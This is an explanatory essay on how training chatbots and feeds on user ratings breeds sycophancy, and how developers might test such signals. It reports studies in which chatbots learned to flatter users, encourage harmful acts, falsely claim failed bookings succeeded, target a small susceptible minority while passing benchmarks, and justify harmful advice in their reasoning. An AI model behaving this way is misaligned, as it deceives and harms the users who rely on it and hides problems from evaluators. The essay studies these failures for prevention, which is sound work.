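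Before releasing an update, OpenAI ran it on fixed sets of test questions, checked its safety, and had experienced staff talk to it. It also ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with other users'. The model generally did well on the test questions, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like it. None of the tests that OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. Some of the staff who talked to the model were concerned about its tone, and some said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

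The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because one of its measures was the thumbs-up rate, which OpenAI had just trained the model to raise. That rate would probably have risen even if the answers had only become more agreeable. The testers' unease was vague, but they were judging the model's behaviour and not just whether they liked its answers.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. The new model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. On Sunday OpenAI responded by changing the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

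OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's personality, reliability or honesty as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even subtle changes. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help with advice that people soon regret. It wouldn't help when months of agreement have made a user like agreement more, for the same reasons that it is hard to choose an objective when preferences can change.

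Concern has since spread well beyond the April update. The Indian Express' *Top AI chatbots endorsed harmful user behaviour in 51% of cases* reports that families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that prolonged conversations with chatbots contributed to their relatives' suicides. The report does not connect these allegations to the update.

### Simulated users who reward bad answers

The year before the update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tested what happens when a developer repeatedly trains a chatbot on its users' ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, the chatbot talked to users simulated by language models, which gave some answers a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, following the researchers' instructions about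 what to reward. The researchers then trained the chatbot on those ratings before the next round.

| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Talking through a personal problem | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | Encourage it |
| Booking travel | Hearing that the booking had worked, when a hidden error had stopped it | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
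| Deciding whether to try something harmful | The conversation after they had tried it and enjoyed it | Leave out the drawbacks so that they would try it |
| Asking about politics | Agreement | Agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The chatbot learned these behaviours within a few rounds, although they often contradicted its safety training. The same happened with a family of Google models, including one with 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as Llama-3-8B.

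Most people who confide in a chatbot about drugs would presumably not reward it for encouraging drug use, so Williams and colleagues also ran the first setting with a mixture of users. In the most uneven mixture, only 2% rewarded encouragement. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and give everyone else appropriate advice.

To see why such a small group matters, suppose susceptible users score encouragement at +1 and sound advice at −1, and all other users do the reverse.

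| What the chatbot does | Average score with 2% susceptible |
|---|---|
| Encourages everybody | −0.96 |
| Gives everybody sound advice | 0.96 |
| Encourages only the susceptible users | 1.00 |

Targeting the susceptible users gains only 0.04, but other users' ratings don't count against it. The chatbot must be able to tell the groups apart. In the experiment, each conversation began with background about the user, which for susceptible users hinted that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The exact hint didn't matter, since results were similar when the background did not reveal that these users were gullible.

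Williams and colleagues tested their trained chatbots on public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language, which mostly failed to detect the damage. Chatbots trained entirely on susceptible users often scored no worse than before training, and when only 2% of users were susceptible, the scores showed no difference. Benchmark questions don't include the hints that set off the behaviour. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's conversations are with susceptible users, and it encourages harm in 90% of those and 1% of the rest. A benchmark that contains no hints will measure 1%. A random sample of real conversations will give 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 1%, or about 2.8%, which still looks like a small problem. To find the 90% rate, a tester has to measure the two groups separately.

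They also tried two remedies. In one, they mixed ordinary safety training into every round. Harmful answers fell only slightly, even when safety data made up three quarters of the training data, but the chatbot did better on the benchmarks. A developer who relied on benchmarks would have concluded that the remedy had worked.

In the other remedy, a second language model read the conversations and removed the harmful ones before the next round of training. This often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, it stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the chatbot learned instead to discourage people from travelling, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. The filter removed only the answers it could recognise as harmful, so training still favoured any others with high ratings.

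Reading the chatbot's reasoning was also an unreliable check. When the researchers had a trained chatbot write out its reasoning before answering, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. Other research suggests that such reasoning may not reflect how a model reaches its answers.

Simulated users can't show how often real people reward harmful answers, because Williams and colleagues decided that in advance. They describe their setting about trying something harmful as unrealistic. Real people can also limit the harm in ways the simulated users couldn't, such as finding out at the airport that they have no ticket, asking a friend, or giving up on the chatbot. The 2% result makes this weakness less serious, since the problem can arise even if only a small minority of a developer's millions of users give such ratings. But it doesn't show whether a particular product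 has such a minority, or whether the chatbot could recognise its members. The researchers considered a trial on real people too costly and possibly unethical. They point to a study by Wen and others, who used real people and found that training on human ratings can teach a model to mislead raters about factual and coding questions.

### Which answers people prefer

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, published in *Science*, studied real people asking for advice. They first gave 11 models three sets of questions and statements and measured how often the answers endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On general requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39% of the time. The paper's summary gives the models' rate as 49% higher. According to The Decoder's explanation of a chart from the paper, the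 differences are in percentage points, with the models 38 to 55 points above the human rate. The typical model therefore endorsed the user's action nearly 90% of the time, rather than the roughly 58% that a reader could infer from the summary.

That rate covers only answers that clearly took a side. The median model gave such answers to 885 of the 3,027 advice questions, and the researchers left out the rest as neutral or only implicitly approving. They report that the models also endorsed users far more often than people did when the answers were counted in other ways.

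The second set consisted of 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers picked posts in which the forum had blamed the writer, and on average the models sided with the writer in 51% of them. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* gives the example of someone who left rubbish in a park that had no bins. The forum thought this was wrong, while a model replied that it was reasonable to hang the rubbish on a tree. On a third set, which included statements about deceiving and hurting people, the models endorsed the actions described 47% of the time.

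In a 2025 preprint with nearly the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues list the models they tested between March and August 2025. These include a version of GPT-4o from November 2024, months before the update that OpenAI withdrew. Chatbots were therefore already siding with users before April 2025, and the rollback could not have removed the tendency.

Critics questioned whether the forum and other human advisers were the right comparison. *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, a reply to a letter in *Science*, accepts that any single human baseline is imperfect, because people use chatbots as advisers, editors, assistants and neutral outsiders, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. Ruth, for example, may want an editor to fix her apology without judging the recital.

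Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two, people imagined being in a dispute and read a reply. In the third, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot based on GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to treat the person's actions as reasonable and justified for half of the participants, and as unreasonable and unjustified for the other half.

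| Live conversations | Affirming chatbot compared with disapproving chatbot |
|---|---|
| How right people thought they had been | 25% higher |
| Willingness to apologise or put things right | 10% lower |
| Rated quality of the answers | 9% higher |
| Likelihood of using it again for similar questions | 13% higher |

People who had received the affirming replies also apologised or admitted fault in fewer of their letters to the other person, 50% compared with 75% for those who had received disapproving replies. They trusted their chatbot more than the second group did, and were about as likely to call it objective. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, told reporters that users know chatbots flatter them but don't realise that the flattery makes them more self-centred.

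The experiments compared approving replies only with disapproving ones, so people may have liked the affirming chatbot better mostly because the other one told them that their behaviour was morally unacceptable. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge the lack of a neutral comparison, but say that people often took neutral replies as approval anyway. In the live conversations nobody knew who had been at fault, so some people may have been right to feel more sure of themselves. The imagined disputes are better evidence that the chatbot's agreement misled people, because the forum had decided against the writer in each one. The effect on how right people felt was also larger there, at 43% and 62%.

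The Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (Lee, 2026) describes a later study by Hall and Hart in which 438 people discussed a relationship problem with a chatbot that validated their view, one that challenged it, or a popular model with no special instructions. People liked the validating chatbot more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt they had learned more, wrote longer messages and explained their thinking in more depth. The popular model had much the same effects as the validating chatbot.

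A developer with all of Hall and Hart's data would have to choose which of these measures to train on. Messages were longer with the challenging chatbot, but enjoyment and the wish to return were higher with the validating one. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated an "objective" chatbot lower on respect than a strongly sycophantic one (3.66 against 4.47), but the number of messages they exchanged with each, a common measure of engagement, was about the same (3.57 and 3.28). Here too, participants did not rate an ordinary chatbot significantly differently from the sycophantic ones.

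In one experiment from *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than others to say that its advice was the most useful. A developer who trained a single chatbot to be chosen as often as possible would make it sycophantic for everybody, including the 45.4% who had picked another style.

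These choices had few consequences for the participants. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) made them matter slightly more by asking people whether a later conversation should use the same chatbot, and telling them that one of their choices would take effect for a randomly selected 1% of participants. A stronger test would let people live with their choice for a while, as with Ruth's request for more repair lessons.

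How strongly such preferences push a model towards agreement depends on the data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human judgements of the kind that developers use to train reward models. The answers people preferred were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. The paper concludes that such data push a model towards agreement only in some cases, depending on whether the user's claim is sound, how open the user is to correction, the subject, and the instructions given to raters. To deal with sycophancy, a developer therefore needs to find the questions on which people reward unwarranted agreement, and doesn't need to throw out all its ratings.

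Changing a chatbot's instructions can also have a large effect. Lee cites a Georgia Tech simulation in which telling a chatbot not to simply agree cut the share of replies endorsing a user's delusions by 73.8%. But a company might not keep such an instruction if users then rated the chatbot lower.

### Ratings of real conversations

Experiments last minutes, and participants know they are being studied. For the Anthropic study *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) instead analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude. They looked for signs of "disempowerment potential", roughly the risk that relying on the chatbot weakens a person's grasp of events or leads them to act on judgements that aren't their own. In some conversations, Claude emphatically confirmed a user's belief that people were persecuting them. In others, it passed firm moral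 judgement on somebody who wasn't there, or wrote a whole personal message that the user apparently sent word for word.

Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand of the conversations studied, or fewer than 1,500 in total. They were considerably more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle. Disempowerment potential became more prevalent over time, and users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more of it.

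Sharma and colleagues suggest this may reflect a tension between what users like in the short term and what keeps them in control of their lives. The finding has an advantage over the experiments because the ratings come from people using a real product for their own purposes. But it is a correlation, and a developer who finds a similar one should check whether the subject of the conversation explains it. Suppose users approve of 80% of personal conversations and 60% of all others, whatever the chatbot writes. If a fifth of conversations are personal, the overall approval rate is 64%. If nine tenths of the worrying conversations are personal, their approval rate is 78%. The 14-point gap would come entirely from the subject. Comparing worrying and ordinary conversations on the same subject would remove this effect.

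If users do reward these conversations, the small share of severe cases doesn't show that training is safe. In simulation, a chatbot learned to target a similarly small group, just 2% of users.

### Writing the options

Training a chatbot this way resembles training a feed to show Ruth whatever keeps her watching, but a feed's operator has some protections that a chatbot's developer lacks. The operator can list every video in its catalogue, remove the worst ones, and record the probability with which it showed each. A chatbot can tell Ruth, when she asks, that she was right to miss the recital, which no video in the catalogue does. Training can also lead it to answers that no person wrote or checked.

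The standard correction for exposure also fails because a chatbot can write so many different answers. If a 100-word answer offered just two reasonable choices at each word, there would be about 10³⁰ possible answers, and a log could contain only a tiny fraction of them. A developer can often calculate how likely the chatbot was to write a particular answer, but these probabilities are so small that weighting ratings by their inverse would let a handful of answers dominate the estimate. Answers missing from the log have no ratings to weight, so the developer needs a reward model to predict how people would rate them. Training then searches for the answers with the highest predicted ratings, some of which the reward model will have overrated.

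Ruth also has less to compare. In a feed she can swipe to the next video, but a chatbot usually gives her one answer, and she can't see the candid one that she might have preferred on reflection. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a study of novices solving machine-learning problems with more and less sycophantic chatbots, found that participants sometimes blamed themselves for the difference. People who do this have no reason to press thumbs-down. One participant thought the sycophantic chatbot had offered no alternative ideas because the participant hadn't asked open-ended questions. Another blamed a worse performance with it on asking uninformed questions.

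The chatbot may also be the user's only source of information about whether it did its job. Ruth can see for herself whether a comedy clip is funny, but the simulated travellers who gave a thumbs-up for a failed booking were rating the chatbot's account of an event they had not seen, so better judgement would not have corrected their rating.

Finally, a chatbot can adapt its answers to what it knows about the user. Many chatbots now store a memory of their users, such as a short profile built from earlier conversations. Jain and Park (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested models using two weeks of real conversations from 38 people. This context tended to make models more sycophantic, or too ready to agree. Stored profiles had the largest effect, increasing sycophancy by 45% in Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more sycophantic even when the context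 did not come from a real user. Models also reflected a user's viewpoint more, but only when they could accurately infer it from the conversations.

The study was small and the effects differed between models. OpenAI wrote of its April update that it had seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. Memory is useful, since Ruth doesn't want to explain every week which bicycle she owns. But the risk of sycophancy increases when a developer also trains on ratings, because a profile can give a chatbot the hints it would need to identify users who reward flattery. A simple check is to ask the chatbot the same questions about disputes with and without each stored profile, and count how often its verdict changes in the user's favour.

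### The case for listening to users

Users' reactions are still useful to a developer. Unlike hired raters, users find out whether the code ran or the recipe worked. Their ratings cost the developer nothing and keep arriving as people find new uses for the chatbot. OpenAI defended these ratings in its own account of the failure, writing that "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong."

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 contain a real fault, such as code that doesn't run. Users press thumbs-down on 30% of the faulty answers and 1% of the others. That produces 30 presses on faulty answers and 9 on sound ones, so 77% of the presses mark a fault the developer should fix. Now suppose that 200 of the 900 sound answers tell people something true but unwelcome, and that users press thumbs-down on 10% of these. The faulty answers then get 30 presses, the unwelcome ones 20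 and the remaining sound ones 7, so the share of presses that mark a fault falls to 53%.

In the second case, a developer still benefits from using the presses to decide which answers to inspect. One answer in ten is faulty overall, compared with more than half of those with a thumbs-down. Training the chatbot directly on the presses will fix some code, but will also teach it to withhold unwelcome truths.

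A user's complaint can be mistaken. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, one participant was sure that their model could not be overfitting (matching its training examples too closely to work on new ones) because it used only six features. The less sycophantic chatbot disagreed, and the participant, who still held the mistaken belief, rated it low for reliability. Yet the study's participants also said that the less sycophantic chatbot gave them more alternative ideas and improved their work more. When people have a task with a result, they can sometimes recognise help that they did not enjoy.

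The subject of a conversation is therefore a reasonable guide to how far to trust a rating. A thumbs-down on a spreadsheet formula probably means that the formula failed, but a thumbs-up on advice about a quarrel shows mainly that the person liked the advice. The friend who waited at the recital cannot rate it. For such questions the developer could ask Ruth a week later what she did and whether she is glad of it. Her answer would depend partly on whether she had rung her friend and on his reply, which the chatbot would not have written.

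## Combining behaviour with other signals and testing the result

The weights that OpenAI gave its reward signals for GPT-4o have a counterpart in the formula that a feed's operator uses to rank posts.

### A score for each post

As in the earlier example of watch time and likes, the operator weights a model's predictions and adds them up:

score = weight of a reply × probability of a reply + weight of a like × probability of a like + …

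Suppose the model makes these predictions for Ruth about two posts, and the operator weights a reply at 10 and a like at 1.

| | Reply | Like | "Show me less" | Score, ignoring "show me less" | Score, with "show me less" at −50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.05 | −0.95 |
| Post B | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.005 | 0.28 | 0.03 |

Post A ranks first if the operator ignores the "show me less" button, and post B ranks first if each press counts −50, although the predictions about Ruth are the same in both cases. Without the penalty, A scores 0.77 higher than B, but Ruth's predicted probability of pressing the button is 0.035 higher for A. B therefore ranks first once the penalty is larger than 0.77 / 0.035 = 22.

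With a weight of 10 for a reply and −50 for a press, one press cancels five replies. That ratio is the operator's value judgement and can't be read from the log. A small penalty would hardly matter because presses are rare. A weight of −1 would lower A's score only from 1.05 to 1.01.

A full ranking formula often has hundreds of further terms and adjustments, according to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), which reports on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms. Platforms would like to find the weights that increase retention most, but have not agreed on a method. Estimating the weights by experiment takes many large, long tests. Estimating them from logs is easier but unreliable, because people with more free time both like more posts and come back more often.

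*Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a paper from a later workshop with staff from 15 platforms, describes how badly the second method can go wrong. The music service Pandora ran a 21-month experiment on how many advertisements it played. When researchers estimated the long-term effects without using the randomisation, many of their methods gave biased answers, and some made a harmful change look beneficial or the reverse. Even with perfect estimates, the operator would learn only which weights bring people back, and choosing retention as the goal is another value judgement.

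### Anchoring the other signals to one button

An operator could pick one response whose meaning it trusts and use it to work out what the others mean, instead of setting every weight by hand. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) call this response an anchor in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*. They treat value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each recommendation and estimate the probability that the person valued it, given everything the person did. That probability can then replace the weighted sum.

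They tested the method on Twitter notifications, using the "See less often" button as the anchor and assuming that nobody presses it on something they value. To illustrate the calculation, suppose an app sends 1,000 notifications about clips. People open 300 and share 80 of those clips. They press "See less often" on 20 notifications. They had opened 15 of those 20 and shared the clips from 3. The operator assumes that half of the 1,000 notifications were unwanted, so people pressed the button on 20 of 500 unwanted ones, or 4%.

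If that rate held everywhere, the 15 presses on opened notifications would imply that 15 / 0.04 = 375 of the opened notifications were unwanted, but people opened only 300. The rate must be higher for opened notifications, because people often open one to see what it is before rejecting it. To estimate the higher rate, the operator looks at notifications it once sent at random, assumes that all of them were unwanted, and finds that people opened 20%. If the same share applies to the main group, people opened 100 of its 500 unwanted notifications and pressed the button on 15 of those, or 15%.

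The other 200 opened notifications were wanted, so there is a 67% chance that a person valued a notification they opened. The 3 presses on shared clips imply that 3 / 0.15 = 20 of the 80 were unwanted, so there is a 75% chance that a person valued a clip they shared.

Milli and colleagues need three assumptions about the anchor. It must depend on value, whatever else the person did. It must not influence the other responses, which is plausible for a button that people usually press last. A press must also be equally strong evidence about value whatever the person did beforehand. Milli later described this approach as assuming that people act rationally on one strong signal instead of on all of them.

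The researchers fitted the model to three days of Twitter data covering millions of users. The table gives the estimated probability that someone valued a notification, given each response. They set the probability at 0.5 before any response, so a figure below 0.5 means the response made it less likely that the person valued the notification.

| Response | Ignoring that people open before rejecting | Full model |
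|---|---|---|
| Opened it from the phone's home screen | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Watched the video | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| Replied | 0.57 | 0.93 |
| Marked the tweet as a favourite | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Retweeted it | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Stayed on the tweet for over 20 seconds | 0.30 | 0.99 |
| Turned these notifications off | 0 | 0 |

The full model put the responses in a plausible order without anyone setting weights. It also learned combinations that a weighted sum can't express. A long time in the app was strong evidence of value if the person had opened the app from the notification (0.91), but not if they were already in the app when they clicked on it (0.64).

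The result depends heavily on the assumptions, as the middle column shows. The researchers also assumed that randomly sent notifications had no value, which can't be exactly right. In the invented example, assuming that 80% of notifications were wanted instead of 50% raises the figure for opening from 67% to 87% and for sharing from 75% to 90%. The order stays the same, but the probabilities are not measurements.

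A more serious worry is that many people never press "See less often" on things they would be better off without. Milli and colleagues note that someone may reply out of anger or watch addictive videos out of temptation, yet their model treats replies and long stays as strong signs of value. Someone who enjoys a quarrel, or stays for a minute and regrets it, may not want to press the button. With this anchor, "value" comes close to meaning whatever people don't reject.

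Milli and colleagues checked only whether the estimates fitted together sensibly. They did not judge the method by engagement because they wanted to measure something different. They also recommended comparing the estimates with survey answers, studying why people press each button, and seeing whether more people complain or leave once the system uses the measure. They had ruled out favourites as an anchor because people use them to bookmark tweets or to end conversations.

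### Quality ratings and the long run

Ranking by predicted engagement is hard to beat for getting people to use a service. Cunningham and colleagues cite a long-running Twitter test in which people with a chronological feed saw about 38% fewer tweets a day than people with a ranked feed. But the ranking in such comparisons also uses other signals, including quality scores that don't depend on who is reading the post. Paid raters may supply these scores, or a model may predict them.

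Most of the platforms gave quality a substantial weight, and participants generally believed that many kinds of quality score increased long-term retention. Facebook tested this by removing some quality terms for a random group, including its penalties for clickbait and for pages crowded with advertisements. After a month the group was more active by most measures, with about 0.4% more views of posts, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had passed that of a group without the change.

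Sigerson and colleagues report that reversals like these are rare. Netflix examined 200 experiments and found that in 95% of them, the decision to launch a change would have been the same at two weeks and at two months. But the workshop named changes to content quality as one of the few areas where reversals are more common. A two-week test is therefore more likely than usual to mislead an operator who is adding a quality term.

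Daily use also responds slowly. Participants said that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the remaining gap shrinks by the same proportion each day, only about 15% of the final effect will have appeared by the end of a seven-day test.

Operators try to get round this with short-term measures that predict long-term results. Participants found that complicated predictions rarely beat the simplest one, the short-term effect on the long-term measure itself. They also warned that a measure can stop predicting long-term results once a team targets it. For example, if people who are active after seven days tend to be active after sixty, a team could send everyone a notification on day seven, which would raise the seven-day figure but might break its link with day sixty.

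*Design and Evaluation of Whole-Page Experience Optimization for E-commerce Search* (2026) suggests that satisfaction scores can work better than clicks for weighting the parts of a search results page. In its experiment at an online shop, weights from clicks raised revenue by 0.04% and weights from a measure of satisfaction by 0.05%, and both raised the click rate by 0.02%. Estimated long-term revenue fell by 0.001% with the click weights and rose by 0.005% with the satisfaction weights. These differences are tiny, and the test lasted only a month, so the long-term figures were presumably forecasts.

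These results mostly concern whether people keep using or paying for a service. They don't show whether a higher-quality feed is better for the people who stay, and much of the evidence comes from company staff or leaked documents that outsiders can't easily check.

### Surveys that feed the ranking

Five of the seven platforms at the earlier workshop already used surveys about individual posts, and several had trained models to predict the answers of people they hadn't asked. One platform reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explain about 4% of the variation. Such predictions are weak for any one person and post, but they may still help across millions of rankings.

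The wording of survey questions strongly affects the answers. Several participants had found it hard to get anything but 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and one YouTube survey used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" to spread the answers out. Platforms also choose questions for the answers they produce. By trying several wordings, a company can find a harmless-sounding question whose answers justify a demotion it already wanted to make. The demotion may be sensible, but presenting it as simply what users asked for would be misleading.

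In 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improved retention. Platforms have since reported some. *Retentive Relevance* (2025) describes a survey measure that increased engagement and retention and reduced exposure to low-quality content when a social media platform added it to the last stage of its ranking. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports gains in engagement, retention and satisfaction from a similar system for short videos. Meta asks randomly selected viewers how well a video matches their interests, according to PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026).

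Li, He and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that the Chinese video platform Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" on about 0.5% of views, and that fewer than 2% of those requests get an answer. A million views therefore produce fewer than 100 answers. These would hardly affect the model if they were mixed in with the behaviour log, so the researchers reserved a small part of the model for the answers and kept behaviour data from overwriting it. They then trained the main ranking to agree more closely with that part.

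Li and colleagues tested the system for seven days in two areas of the platform. Satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, dissatisfied answers fell by 0.7% and 1.1%, and watch time rose by about half a percent in both. The team concludes that the gains reflect sustained value to users, but a week is too short to establish that. The app also shows the question only after someone has watched for seven seconds or half the video, so the answers leave out people who swiped away at once.

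To check that the answers were meaningful, the researchers showed that satisfied viewers engaged with a video more than usual and dissatisfied viewers less. This rules out viewers tapping answers at random, but it doesn't help an operator that doubts engagement as a signal, because a question that only duplicated watch time would pass the same check.

Developers of chatbots choose signals in a similar way. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) examined how reactions to Meta's AI assistant correlated with continued use in a person's second week. "Love" reactions had the strongest positive correlation, followed by thumbs-up, while thumbs-down correlated with leaving. The analysis controlled for some differences between users, such as first-day use, but people who already like an assistant may both react warmly and return. Choosing a signal for its correlation with retention also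 does not protect against flattery that brings people back.

### Buttons and settings

Operators can also let people change their feeds directly, by blocking an account, muting a word or pressing "show me less". People can use these controls at any time, unlike a survey, and using one is an explicit request to change the feed, which pressing "like" is not. Facebook added a "Not Interested" button for its short videos in 2025, according to Tubefilter's *Meta’s TikTok-ification continues with a new algorithm for Facebook Reels* (2025).

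Most platforms at the workshop said that, apart from following accounts, only a few percent of users used such controls. When Meta let people choose to hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so, but when it hid the numbers by default, 35% left them hidden. One platform found that prompts and more visible buttons could increase use as much as tenfold. An operator therefore can't infer from low use that people are content with their settings.

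The few presses are still useful. In 2022 Facebook trained a model to predict which posts people would dismiss and used its predictions in ranking. The share of posts that people called worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. The operator doesn't need Ruth to press the button often, as long as enough people with similar tastes do.

Some people press controls to influence what others see, as when organised groups report an opponent's posts. Platforms respond by capping how much one person's presses count, or by giving less weight to accounts that misuse the controls. The anchor method would treat a coordinated campaign as evidence that the posts have no value.

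User controls should do what they appear to do. Stray and colleagues cite research suggesting that controls with no effect can make people more satisfied, while some people don't notice large effects from controls that work. So an operator should test a "show me less" button by counting how many similar posts people see after pressing it, as well as asking whether they like having it.

### Deciding whether to train on a signal

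Suppose Ruth's app wants to add a new signal to its training target, such as replies. The operator could require the following evidence first.

| Check | Evidence to demand | Result that should stop training | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | A written claim about what the signal shows, and interviews about why people gave it | People often gave it for another reason | User researchers outside the ranking team |
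| Exposure | Recorded probabilities of showing each item, and some random choices | Viewers had no chance to see the alternatives, or correcting for exposure reverses the result | Statisticians |
| Design | Randomised defaults, such as automatic play | The apparent preference disappears when the default changes | Statisticians and designers |
| Self-control | Return visits, use of limits, and response to suggested breaks | Sessions lengthen while visits fall or more people set limits | A safety team, with viewers free to set their own limits |
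| Stated wishes | A survey about the new picks and a baseline chosen in advance | People want the new picks less than the baseline | User researchers |
| Changed tastes | A held-out group and a neutral menu, over months | A change beyond a limit set in advance, or one the operator has ruled out | A panel that includes users and outsiders |
| Uneven harm | Separate results for young, heavy and vulnerable users | Serious harm to one group, even if the average improves | A safety team that can block the release |

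The last row is included because averages can hide a problem. Cunningham and colleagues point out that an average change of 1% across all users may come from a 10% change among a tenth of them. YouTube researchers have worked on reducing "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who see the most of it, instead of only lowering the average.

Seven checks will also produce false alarms. If the checks are independent and each has a 5% chance of failing a harmless signal, the chance that at least one fails it is 1 − 0.95⁷, or about 30%. A failure should therefore pause training until the operator has repeated the test on new people. A small test that finds no problem does not count as a pass.

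Much of this is established practice. Large platforms routinely run randomised tests and add quality scores and survey predictions to their rankings, and at least seven have tested a single feature for three months or more. Sigerson and colleagues report that launch decisions depend on human judgement as well as measured effects. Professional standards for educational and psychological tests require evidence of what a measure means and what follows from using it, and Milli and colleagues apply these standards to recommenders. The stopping results and the division of responsibility are a proposal that combines these practices with the earlier checks, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

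For replies on Ruth's app, suppose the exposure and design checks find no problem, and a trial of rewarding replies lengthens sessions by 4%. Interviews show that a third of replies were complaints. In a survey about 1,600 of the new picks and 1,600 baseline clips, viewers want 61% of the new picks and 66% of the baseline clips. Chance would typically move that 5-point difference by less than 2 points, so the operator should stop rewarding replies, even though doing so lengthened sessions.

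The operator can still use replies as one input to a model that predicts survey answers. That model may learn that a reply to a repair lesson usually means interest, while a reply to an outrage clip often doesn't. The operator should then rerun the checks on the new ranking with the same survey question and limits, so that nobody can make a failed signal pass by rewording the test.
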